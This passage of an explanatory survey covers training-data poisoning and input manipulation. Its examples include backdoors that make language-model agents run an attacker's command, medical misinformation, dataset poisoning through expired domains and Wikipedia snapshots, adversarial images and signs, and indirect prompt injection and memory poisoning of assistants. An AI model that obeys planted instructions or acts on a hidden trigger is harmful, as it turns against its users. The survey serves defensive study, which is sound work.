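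The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could already be on the target's computer. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
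|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 tries for each prompt raises the figures. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7 percent would mean that about one try in 13 succeeds, and 10.5 percent that about one in 290 does. But an attacker may need only one success, and the agent may encounter the trigger many times.

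All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the rise from row to row reflects model size. This supports Bowen and colleagues on a behaviour for which their own evidence was inconclusive. The comparison does not test whether the required number of documents stays constant as the collection grows.

The false text in this experiment totaled 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much lower rates, and at 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes ran the command. An amount of text close to Souly and colleagues' 420,000 tokens can therefore plant a harmful action, not just gibberish, but much less reliably.

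### False facts have to compete with true ones

Medical misinformation needs no trigger, because anyone who asks about the topic may get the false answer. Alber and colleagues (2025), at New York University, tested how little of it would affect a model. They inserted AI-written falsehoods into the Pile, a public collection of training text that includes medical literature. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* that harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent when they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 false articles cost $5 to generate.

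Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* adds that over 7 percent of the model's answers were harmful at that rate, and over 10 percent when the share of false text was ten times higher. These figures include harmful answers that a model trained on clean text would also have given, so they overstate the effect of the false text. The 4.8 percent increase is the better measure because it compares the poisoned model with one trained on clean text.

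The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on five standard medical tests. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, described this as unexpected. The result resembles the earlier examples in which a fault affected too few test cases to lower the overall score.

Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100, which almost any attacker could afford. Their estimate keeps the false share at 0.001 percent, so it assumes that the number of false articles needed grows with the training data. Souly and colleagues rejected that assumption for backdoors, but it may be more reasonable for medical misinformation. The medical topics Alber's team considered each appear in The Pile more than 200,000 times on average, and true statements about vaccines contradict the false ones, whereas nothing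 on the web contradicts a made-up trigger. An experiment that held the number of false articles constant while adding clean text would test the assumption.

An attacker may instead want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with otherwise identical models trained on clean text. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

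Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the corrupted share of the training text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how much dilution helps. Cutting the corrupted share to a tenth of its original value cuts the damage to a hundredth when a is 2, to a tenth when a is 1, and only to about a third when a is 0.5.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2, meaning that the damage grows with ε². A small amount of poison shifts the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Training on clean text had brought the parameters to a smooth minimum of the error, and near such a minimum the error grows with the square of the distance from it. In the experiments, however, the exponents were not whole numbers and changed with the model's size and the length of its training. Halder and colleagues show mathematically that this can happen when a few extreme examples carry much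 of the useful information. Limiting the influence of such examples keeps out some of the poison but also discards part of what the model needs to learn.

Since Δ depends on the share of corrupted tokens, the formula suggests that adding clean text protects a model's general quality. The experiment does not fully prove this, because the models in each comparison were trained on equal amounts of text. A higher share of corrupted tokens therefore always meant a higher number.

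### Getting false text into the collection

All these experimenters put the false data into the training set themselves, which an outsider cannot do directly. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get data in.

One way to corrupt training data depends on how developers share collections of pictures. Storing hundreds of millions of images is expensive and raises copyright problems, so a collection is often just a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. When the owner of a site stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned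 images.

Someone who buys domains that host a dataset's pictures can replace the pictures but not their captions, so the buyer can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. In one test on a copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 percent of trials. In another test, the same number of replacements made the model classify a chosen picture as not safe for work in more than 90 percent of trials.

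The researchers also bought some of the expired domains, returned an error message instead of a picture, and logged who asked for the files. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads of the collections that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already poisoned the collections and found none. The one suspicious domain in a collection of 3 million images belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

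The other route is through Wikipedia, which many developers include in their training text. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time is unlikely to be collected. But developers use official copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month, copying the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can predict to within minutes when Wikipedia will copy a given article and insert a falsehood just beforehand. The falsehood stays in the copy even after editors correct the live article. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text this way. The altered text would make up about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a typical collection for training language models. That is some 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of their largest model.

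Carlini and colleagues warned Wikipedia and the maintainers of the ten image collections they had studied. Six of the collections now follow their recommendations for integrity checks, which show whether a downloaded file matches the original. But three collections that came out after the first version of the paper had no such checks, and a buyer could control at least 0.01 to 0.02 percent of each for $1,000. Anyone can also publish a new page that is false from the start, which no integrity check would catch. Kowatek writes that Alber and colleagues hid their false text from readers by putting it in parts of web pages that browsers do not display.

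### Inclusion, filtering and later training

A developer may not use a page that an attacker publishes. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting their text into the training set, not producing enough examples, and that the 250-document result therefore helps defenders more than attackers. If a developer keeps a random 5 percent of the pages it finds, an attacker who publishes 6,000 false pages can expect about 300 to get through, and almost certainly more than 250. But selection is rarely random, and a filter that catches one of the pages may catch them all, however many the attacker publishes.

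The documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment should be easy to filter because they end in hundreds of random tokens. Hu and colleagues made theirs harder to detect. In one version, the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger. In the other, they stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about routine computer maintenance. The prose version usually worked better, and it has no unusual format for a filter to detect.

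Small amounts of poisoned data are also hard for statistical filters to detect. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents such a filter for systems that combine text and images, and acknowledges that its rules can miss small sets of poisoned examples. In one of its tests, the attack succeeded 97.6 percent of the time even with a simpler filter that always removed 5 percent of the data.

After pre-training, developers normally fine-tune a model and then give it preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Either stage might remove the effects of the poison. Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish backdoor through these stages, but they found that more pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made a model switch to German. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful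 requests planted a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time. Clean preference training then deactivated it.

Other attacks survived later training. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the file-path backdoor worked on 92.0 percent of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after a final stage of practice on computer tasks. It was barely detectable after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which it would later receive instructions. A developer who tested for the backdoor only at that point could have wrongly concluded that there was none. TechSpot reports that fine-tuning on instructions did not repair Alber and colleagues' medical models either.

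*Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered the attack's success rate only from 81 to 80 percent. In a smaller model, two rounds of preference training lowered it from 60 to 51 percent, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more, from 63.8 to 51.2 percent.

These experiments differ in the amount of poisoned data, the stage at which it entered training and the behaviour the model learned from it, so they do not directly contradict one another. Together they show that later training sometimes works as a defence. A developer who does not know the trigger has no simple way to check whether the defence worked in a particular model.

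### Attempts outside the laboratory

When a chatbot repeats a falsehood outside the laboratory, it is often unclear whether the model learned it in training, because many chatbots search the web while composing an answer. Repeating a false page found in a search does not change the model's parameters, and the error may disappear when the page does. A model that learned the falsehood in training can repeat it without an internet connection, even after the page is gone.

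Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a 2025 case as a successful backdoor. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and users could then bypass the safety restrictions of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Banerjee and Aarne attribute this to training on the planted text. However, text designed to override a model's restrictions can also work when the model reads it during a web search, which DeepSeek's chat service offered. DeepSeek has published R1's parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can test the trigger offline. If it works there but fails on a similar model trained before the text appeared, training is the likely cause.

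Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, tries to corrupt AI training data. Its anonymous organisers ask website owners to serve faulty material, including program code with subtle errors, to the software that collects pages for AI companies. A website owner can count how often that software fetches the material, but the count does not show whether the material passed the developer's filters or changed a model. The figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to the project's chances, because faulty code without a trigger competes with the vast amount of working code on the web, much as false medical claims compete with true ones. Because the project is public, developers can also look for its material and exclude it.

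The Pravda network, a group of websites that repeats pro-Russian claims in many languages, publishes millions of articles a year for very few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. NewsGuard asked about claims the network was known to spread, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary users receive them. Seven of the chatbots cited the network's articles, which suggests they found them through search. The chatbots may also have learned some of the claims in training, but a test with search switched on cannot distinguish those claims from ones found through search.

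A controlled trial could show whether a model had learned false data planted on public websites. Researchers could invent 20 harmless facts, such as the founding dates of imaginary villages, and publish ten of them, chosen at random, on ordinary websites. Once a developer had trained a new model on text collected since then, they would switch off its search function and ask about all 20 facts in several different wordings. If the model reproduced the published facts but did no better than guessing on the other ten, it must have learned the published ones from the planted pages.

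## False and distorted inputs when a case is decided

A system trained on sound data can still decide wrongly if someone gives it false or distorted information about a new case. In the claims office's original files, every record and label is correct, and the cutoff learned from them is 200. A fraudster whose invented expenses come to 260 reports 190 instead, and the claim passes. This is called evasion. Retraining on the same records would not prevent it, because the cutoff would still be 200.

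How people alter an input depends on what the system reads. A claimant can write false facts on a form. People can use a computer to calculate tiny changes to thousands of pixels in an image, or a printer to make something that changes what a car's camera sees. Anyone who publishes a web page can plant text in it for a language model to read. Inputs can also be unintentionally wrong, as when a medical sensor reads less accurately on dark skin.

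### What a false report costs

The fraudster who reports 190 gives up 70. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this trade as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant sees it and may change the input at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury scores a point when the decision is right for the original input, so it has to anticipate Contestant's response when choosing the rule.

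Suppose every claimant would give up any amount below 80 to avoid an investigation. With the cutoff at 200, people who would have claimed anything up to nearly 280 can trim their claims and pass. The office can lower the cutoff to 120. Someone who would have claimed 260 would then have to give up 140, which is too much, while someone who would have claimed 190 gives up 70 and passes. The cutoff of 120 therefore passes the same people that a cutoff of 200 would have passed if nobody had trimmed their claims.

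This harms honest claimants. If genuine claims average 100 with a standard deviation of 45, about 1 percent of them exceed 200, but a third exceed 120. Those claimants must either ask for less than the office owes them or go through an investigation. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the expected cost to people who qualify the "social burden", and criticises earlier work for looking only at the institution's accuracy. The burden is also uneven. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) compares the ability to alter one's inputs to test preparation, which tends to vary with income and race. At the claims office, a household that cannot spare 80 faces investigation more often than one that can.

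The office also has to guess the figure of 80. If fraudsters fear prosecution and would give up nearly 130, the cutoff of 120 passes frauds of almost 250. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that a rule can be perfect under one assumed cost and make errors under another. In practice, a rough guess may be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, deliberately using wrong costs. It still beat a standard classifier, even when there was little gaming. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions a different assumption, that people calculate their best response perfectly.

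Finding the best rule is computationally tractable when each input value has its own cost, regardless of how a person reaches it. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general cost functions, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard.

Keeping the cutoff secret gives limited protection, because the rule may leak or outsiders may work it out from its decisions. A claimant who finds out whether each claim was flagged can locate a cutoff between 0 and 256 to the nearest whole number with eight trial claims, by halving the range each time. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) adds that people try to improve their outcomes even when they do not know the rule. Secrecy also keeps honest claimants from learning why the office flagged their claims.

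### True facts chosen for their effect

Some people change an input without saying anything false. Hardt and colleagues start from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads and truthfully report the number on the application.

Under the definition used here, the unread books are evasion if they get the wrong pupil admitted, because the parents altered an input to cause a wrong decision. But the books are not falsified data, since an inspector who checked the application would find every one of them in the attic. Checking facts therefore doesn't prevent this kind of evasion, though it does work against the fraudster's invented expenses. The school would instead have to give less weight to things that are easy to change.

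Other strategic changes do no damage. A student who studies and retakes an entrance test may be better prepared, in which case the correct decision has changed along with the input. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) distinguishes such changes from those that leave the correct decision the same. It also describes activists who reword their posts, or post screenshots, to get past automated moderation. If the original posts broke no rule, this isn't evasion, because the alteration leads to the correct decision.

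An honest claimant entitled to 260 might split the claim into two of 130 to avoid a needless investigation, and a fraudster might do the same. Only the fraudster's split is evasion, but the forms would look alike, so the office can tell the two cases apart only by finding out whether the expenses were real.

Job applicants already have a reason to try something similar. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added self-promotional text with no new qualifications to résumés that a language model then ranked. The text reliably moved applicants up when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed once many did. This makes sense for a ranking, because giving everyone the same boost leaves the order unchanged. With a fixed cutoff, the trick keeps working however many people use it, since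 every claimant who trims their number below 200 passes.

### Many small changes that add up

People who alter a picture can spread the change so thinly that a viewer hardly notices it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why this works. A linear rule multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights raises every input that has a positive weight by a tiny amount ε, and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction:

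change in score = ε × m × n

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.05, each input adds only 0.0005. The table compares these aligned changes with random changes of the same size. The random changes partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of n.

| Inputs | Aligned changes | Random changes (typical size) |
|---|---|---|
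| 1 (a claim) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 grey image) | 0.39 | 0.014 |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour image) | 75 | 0.19 |

A system can therefore classify a picture correctly despite ordinary camera noise and misclassify it after calculated changes that are no larger. The comparison assumes that the weights stay the same size as the number of inputs grows. Training may shrink them, which would reduce the totals in both columns. The claims office is not at risk from this method because its rule has only one input.

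Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to fool a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the model's error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent, although people could still read the digits. They also fooled neural networks by calculating whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error. Pictures that fool one model often fool another trained on different data, so an attacker can develop them on a substitute model.

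It is doubtful that linearity explains the failures of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along the direction of adversarial attacks and found them unusually non-linear there, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) includes the rival explanation that networks rely on patterns that help predict the label but that small changes can destroy. The arithmetic is still correct for linear rules, and the attack derived from it still fools deep networks.

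### Signs that cars misread

An attacker can rarely edit the images from a car's camera, but can alter the objects in front of the camera. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from leading US brands. These attacks use printed patches to stop a car from detecting a stop sign or a speed limit sign. They had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent on research models.

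Part of the difference comes from the cars' memory. Once a car detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, so a patch has to hide the sign at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the patch works 90 percent of the time at each, independently, it hides the sign at all of them in only 0.9^20, or 12 percent, of approaches. With a fake sign, memory helps the attacker, because the car has to detect the fake only once. If the car has a 10 percent chance of detecting it at each of the same 20 moments, it will do so at least once in 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent, of approaches.

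Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested fake signs that look to people like advertising or graffiti. The fakes succeeded 97 percent of the time against the sign recognition in cars from two leading brands, and 83.3 percent on average in physical tests at various distances, angles and light levels. The tests covered only two commercial systems and two types of sign, so they don't establish a rate for cars in general. But they show that the low success rate of older patches did not prove cars safe from such attacks, which can make a car brake hard in moving traffic for a phantom stop sign.

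### A sensor that reads too high

Input data can be misleading even when nobody has tampered with it. A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much light gets through. Even if the device contains no learned model, its reading is input data for any system that uses it to decide who needs treatment. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes an experiment on live pigs in which skin pigment weakened the sensor's response to changes in oxygen.

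In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five pulse oximeter models that England's health service had given people to use at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 24 intensive care units, they compared 11,018 readings from 903 patients with blood tests taken at the same time, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. For the same true oxygen level, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

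This error matters when a decision depends on a threshold. Patients in the home scheme were supposed to seek medical help if their oximeter read 94 percent or below. When a blood test showed 92 percent or less, the oximeter read above 94 percent, and so gave no warning, in 7.6 to 62.2 percent of measurements on dark skin and 1.2 to 26.9 percent on light skin, depending on the model. False alarms were less common on dark skin.

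A one-point shift in a device's average reading can greatly change how often its readings exceed a given level. If a device reads a true level of 92 as 93 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, about 31 percent of its readings exceed 94. If the average rises by one point, half of them do.

Because the patients were critically ill, poor circulation may have made the bias worse than it would be at home. Only 16 percent of the blood tests showed 92 percent or less, so the error rates are less certain than the number of readings suggests. But the direction of the bias agrees with earlier work. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a study of patients with readings of 92 to 96 percent, in which the true level was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of Black patients and 3.6 percent of white patients.

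The usual quality test would not reveal the problem. The international standard requires observations from only ten people, sets no requirement for skin tone, and uses a single measure of overall error. That measure barely changed with skin tone in the study by Martin and colleagues. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends testing at least 150 people with varied skin tones, but would still allow a difference of 1.5 points, the largest in the study.

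Engineers can correct this fault in the sensor, and, unlike with fraud, no one will adapt to get around the correction. In the pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a prototype that used lasers instead of light-emitting diodes gave almost the same readings on dark and light skin. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) also conclude from calculations in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* that light of a single wavelength could minimise the bias.

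### Text planted for a language model

Many language models look up documents in a collection before they answer. These documents are input data, so anyone who can add to the collection can change the answers without changing the training. *TRIS* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding five false documents per question made the model give the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time.

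Accidental errors in a collection can do similar harm. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) turned exam questions from 57 subjects into short reference articles and made corrupted versions of each. A model with 8 billion parameters answered 42.3 percent of the questions correctly with no articles, 98.6 percent with accurate ones, and 27 percent with articles that stated a wrong answer, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. Articles with irrelevant filler or mistyped numbers did much less damage, because the model could still use what it had learned in training.

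The false articles were meant to represent outdated or badly entered facts, not attacks, but the model could not have told the difference from their wording. The effect was as large as it was partly because each article was written around one exam question. Documents in an ordinary collection seldom state the whole answer so directly.

Planted text can also contain instructions. A model receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has found web text planted to get an advertisement past an automated review. Li and colleagues describe a similar attack using pictures, in which small changes to an image made a model leak its conversations.

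In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 language models ordinary computer tasks, such as fixing a program, and planted hostile instructions in the files and messages the models would read. The instructions influenced the models' actions in 19.6 percent of runs on average, from 3.2 percent for the most resistant model to 41.9 percent for the least resistant. No model explicitly refused in more than 1 percent of runs. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

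People who keep trying can find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks misses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. However, the participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker often cannot.

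Some assistants also store facts about their users and recall them in later conversations. A planted instruction normally loses its effect when the conversation ends, but a false memory can influence an answer weeks later (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). Microsoft (2026) found 50 attempts to plant such memories, from 31 companies, in 60 days of email traffic. Web pages offered a button labelled "Summarize with AI" that also sent the reader's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were ordinary businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

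### Training on altered cases

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against small computed changes. During training, developers repeatedly generate altered pictures that fool the current model and teach it the correct labels for them. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models trained this way with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, depending on the task.

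On a standard set of small photographs, the most resistant model correctly classified 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures and 75.3 percent of pictures altered to mislead it. The best ordinary model correctly classified 99.5 percent of unaltered pictures. The attacks could change each pixel by at most about 3 percent of its range, so the result does not cover larger changes or stickers on signs. The models compared date from 2018 to 2024, and newer ones may do better.

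Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If the ordinary model gets every altered picture wrong, the resistant model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7 percent of all pictures, since 5.9 × 0.93 roughly equals 75.3 × 0.07. Few systems face attacks that often. But the break-even point is much lower for uses such as driving, where misreading one altered stop sign may do more harm than mislabeling a hundred cats in a photo album.

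Defences for language models involve a similar trade-off. Nguyen and colleagues found that stricter instructions in the model's prompt reduced the success rate of a selection of especially successful attacks from 58.2 to 14.3 percent, but also reduced the number of tasks completed, by an amount that differed between models. Separate classifiers that screen text for unsafe content were much less effective, reducing the rate only to about 44 percent. *RAGSentinel* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Attackers write false documents to look relevant, fluent and plausible, so a filter that examines only the text relies on qualities the attackers control.

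### Checking against an independent source

The claims office can compare the reported 190 with a landlord's or employer's record, which the claimant did not write. If that record shows that the expenses never existed, the office can detect the lie even if the claimant knows the cutoff well. The medical review *Pulse Oximetry* recommends a blood test when an oximeter reading is doubtful. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) compares what a person sees on a résumé with the text software extracts from the file, which exposes instructions written in white on a white page.

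Such checks help only to the extent that the second source is independent of the first. Another pulse oximeter would add little, because all five models in the study by Martin and colleagues read higher on darker skin. Two forms filled in by the same claimant can contain the same lie. *RAGSentinel* checks for agreement among the documents that a model retrieves, but if an attacker has planted all of them, they will agree on the false answer.

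A second source also takes money or time, and sometimes does not exist. A hospital cannot take a blood sample from every patient who uses a fingertip oximeter at home. It could test only patients whose readings are near the threshold, but an oximeter that reads several points too high would exclude some of the sickest patients.

### Declining to decide

A system can also pass a case to a person when the case differs too much from its training examples. A digit reader could reject a letter from another alphabet instead of reading it as a digit, and the claims office could send a form with an unfamiliar combination of circumstances to a case worker. This is a sensible response to gaps in coverage and to drift, since the rule was learned from few or no such cases.

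It is a weaker defence against evasion. The fraudster chose to claim 190 because that is an ordinary amount. Developers also cannot rely on a model's confidence to identify altered pictures. One of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. After adversarial training it misclassified 17.9 percent, but its average confidence in those mistakes was still 81.4 percent.

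Referral also gives staff more work: if the office refers 5 percent of 100,000 claims, they have 5,000 more cases to read. A group of fraudsters could overload them with odd-looking claims. Honest people in unusual circumstances, such as the large families missing from the office's files, would then wait longest for a decision. The office can limit that harm by paying claimants while a case worker reads their claims, at the risk of paying some fraudsters too.

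## How far false data can be detected or made harmless

Nobody can check every record in a large training set the way a case worker can phone a landlord about one doubtful claim. Developers therefore look for statistical signs of false records, choose training methods that limit the effect of a few false records, or test the finished model for planted responses.

### Removing records that stand out

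According to Cinà and colleagues, the usual argument for filtering is that a false record must differ from the honest ones to have any effect, so it should look like an outlier. The dishonest clerk's 20 invented claims for 700, which moved the office's cutoff from 200 to 250, were outliers of this kind.

Suppose the office deletes every genuine-labelled claim above some limit before it calculates the cutoff. The clerk will then invent claims exactly at the limit. To move the cutoff to 250, the clerk has to raise the genuine average from 100 to 200. The 100 honest records lie on average 100 below that target, and each invented record lies above it by the limit minus 200. The two sides balance when

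false records needed = (100 × 100) / (limit − 200)

The right-hand column of the table shows the drawback, assuming as before that honest claims from large families average 250 with a standard deviation of 45.

| Highest genuine-labelled claim kept | False records needed | Honest large-family claims deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 20 | 0% |
| 400 | 50 | under 0.1% |
| 300 | 100 | 13% |
| 250 | 200 | 50% |
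| 210 | 1,000 | 81% |
| 200 | no number is enough | 87% |

A limit of 250 makes the clerk's task ten times harder, but it also deletes half of the large families' honest claims, and any tighter limit deletes more. The office might not notice this harm, because the limit deletes fewer than one in 1,000 honest claims from smaller households. If the office sets a separate cutoff for large families, losing the upper half of their honest claims lowers that cutoff from 350 to about 332 and raises the share of honest large families flagged from 1.3 to 3.4 percent. With a limit of 200, the share rises to about 8 percent.

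The office could avoid this harm by reading the rejected records instead of deleting them. If large families make up a fifth of 100 genuine claims, a limit of 250 means reading about ten files. A company that collects millions of web pages can't do the same.

### What filters do to small groups

*Like Oil and Water* (2025) measured this kind of harm in image classifiers trained with EPIC, a defence that drops training examples that remain isolated from the rest while the model learns. EPIC was effective against poison, but it also removed examples from under-represented groups. Accuracy on the worst-served group was up to almost 40 percent lower than with training methods designed to protect such groups. That gap overstates the harm from the filter alone, because the protective methods would also have beaten ordinary training. Overall accuracy made the defence look better than it was, because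 the groups it harmed were small.

One remedy is to look for outliers within each group. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes a filter that searches each combination of subgroup and label separately. It removes a suspect batch from one combination at a time, retrains the model, and checks the result on clean data. The claims office would then compare a large family's claim with those of other large families.

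Separate cutoffs for each group protect honest large families, but they also make the large families' cutoff easier to move. Suppose the office keeps claims labelled genuine only if they are at most 150 above their group's average, which sets the cutoff at 400 for large families and 250 for everyone else. If large families have 20 genuine claims on file, 40 false records raise their cutoff by 50. Raising the other cutoff by 50 takes 160 false records, because that group has 80 genuine claims.

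### When the attacker knows the filter

An office seldom knows the right limit in advance, so many filters derive it from the data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters. One discards the records farthest from the average of their class, and another measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages. A third trains a model on all the data and discards the records it fits worst. A fourth discards records that depart from the main patterns of variation in the data, and the last discards those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

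All five calculate what is normal from data that include the false records. If the claims office discards the 5 percent of genuine-labelled records farthest from their average, it removes six of its 120. All six are the clerk's, but 14 of the clerk's records remain, and the cutoff is still 237.

None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the data filters, so they designed three new ones to evade them. By adding 3 percent false data, these attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3 to 24 percent, and that of a system that sorts film reviews into positive and negative from 12 to 29 percent.

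The attacks put many false records in almost the same place. This works against the neighbour filter because each of the clerk's 20 identical claims has 19 others at distance zero and so looks normal, whereas a single honest claim for 380 with nothing near it looks suspicious. Against the other filters, the attacker searches for the most harmful records that stay within the filter's limits.

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test set and the training method, which few real attackers would have. They also used simple linear models, and a person reading the records might have noticed something odd. Even so, tests that use only attackers who ignore the filter are weak evidence that it works.

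### Averages that a few records cannot move

The office can keep outliers in its data and limit their effect by replacing its averages with medians. The clerk's 20 claims for 700 then move the median of the genuine records from 100 to about 111, and the cutoff only from 200 to 206. A single invented claim for 10,200, which would have moved the cutoff based on averages by 50, moves the median by less than 1. To push the cutoff to 250, the clerk would need about 97 false records, almost as many as the office has genuine ones.

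Twenty real but unusual claims move the median as little as 20 false ones do. In complete files, a fifth of all claims come from large families. A single cutoff based on averages is then 230 and flags about two thirds of honest large families, while one based on medians is about 214 and flags nearly four fifths.

For large collections, statisticians often split the records into batches, average each batch and take the median of those averages. This fails when most batches contain a false record. If the office splits its 120 records labelled genuine into ten batches, each containing two that the clerk invented, every batch average is about 200, and so is the median of those averages. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, analyse the reverse order, taking the median of each batch and then averaging the medians. This gives about 110 in the example. Their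 proof covers symmetric distributions, in which high and low values are equally common.

### Spectral signatures

A poisoned picture may have no extreme pixels, so filters on the raw data may miss it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) instead examines the features that a trained network computes from each picture. The trigger strongly predicts the false label, so training should amplify it, and the features of pictures that contain it should then differ clearly from those of other pictures.

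The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each label, collect the features of all examples with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples and train a new network on the rest.

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, 250 false examples were enough to make a network misclassify about 90 percent of pictures with the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the misclassification rate for such pictures was within 1 percent of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

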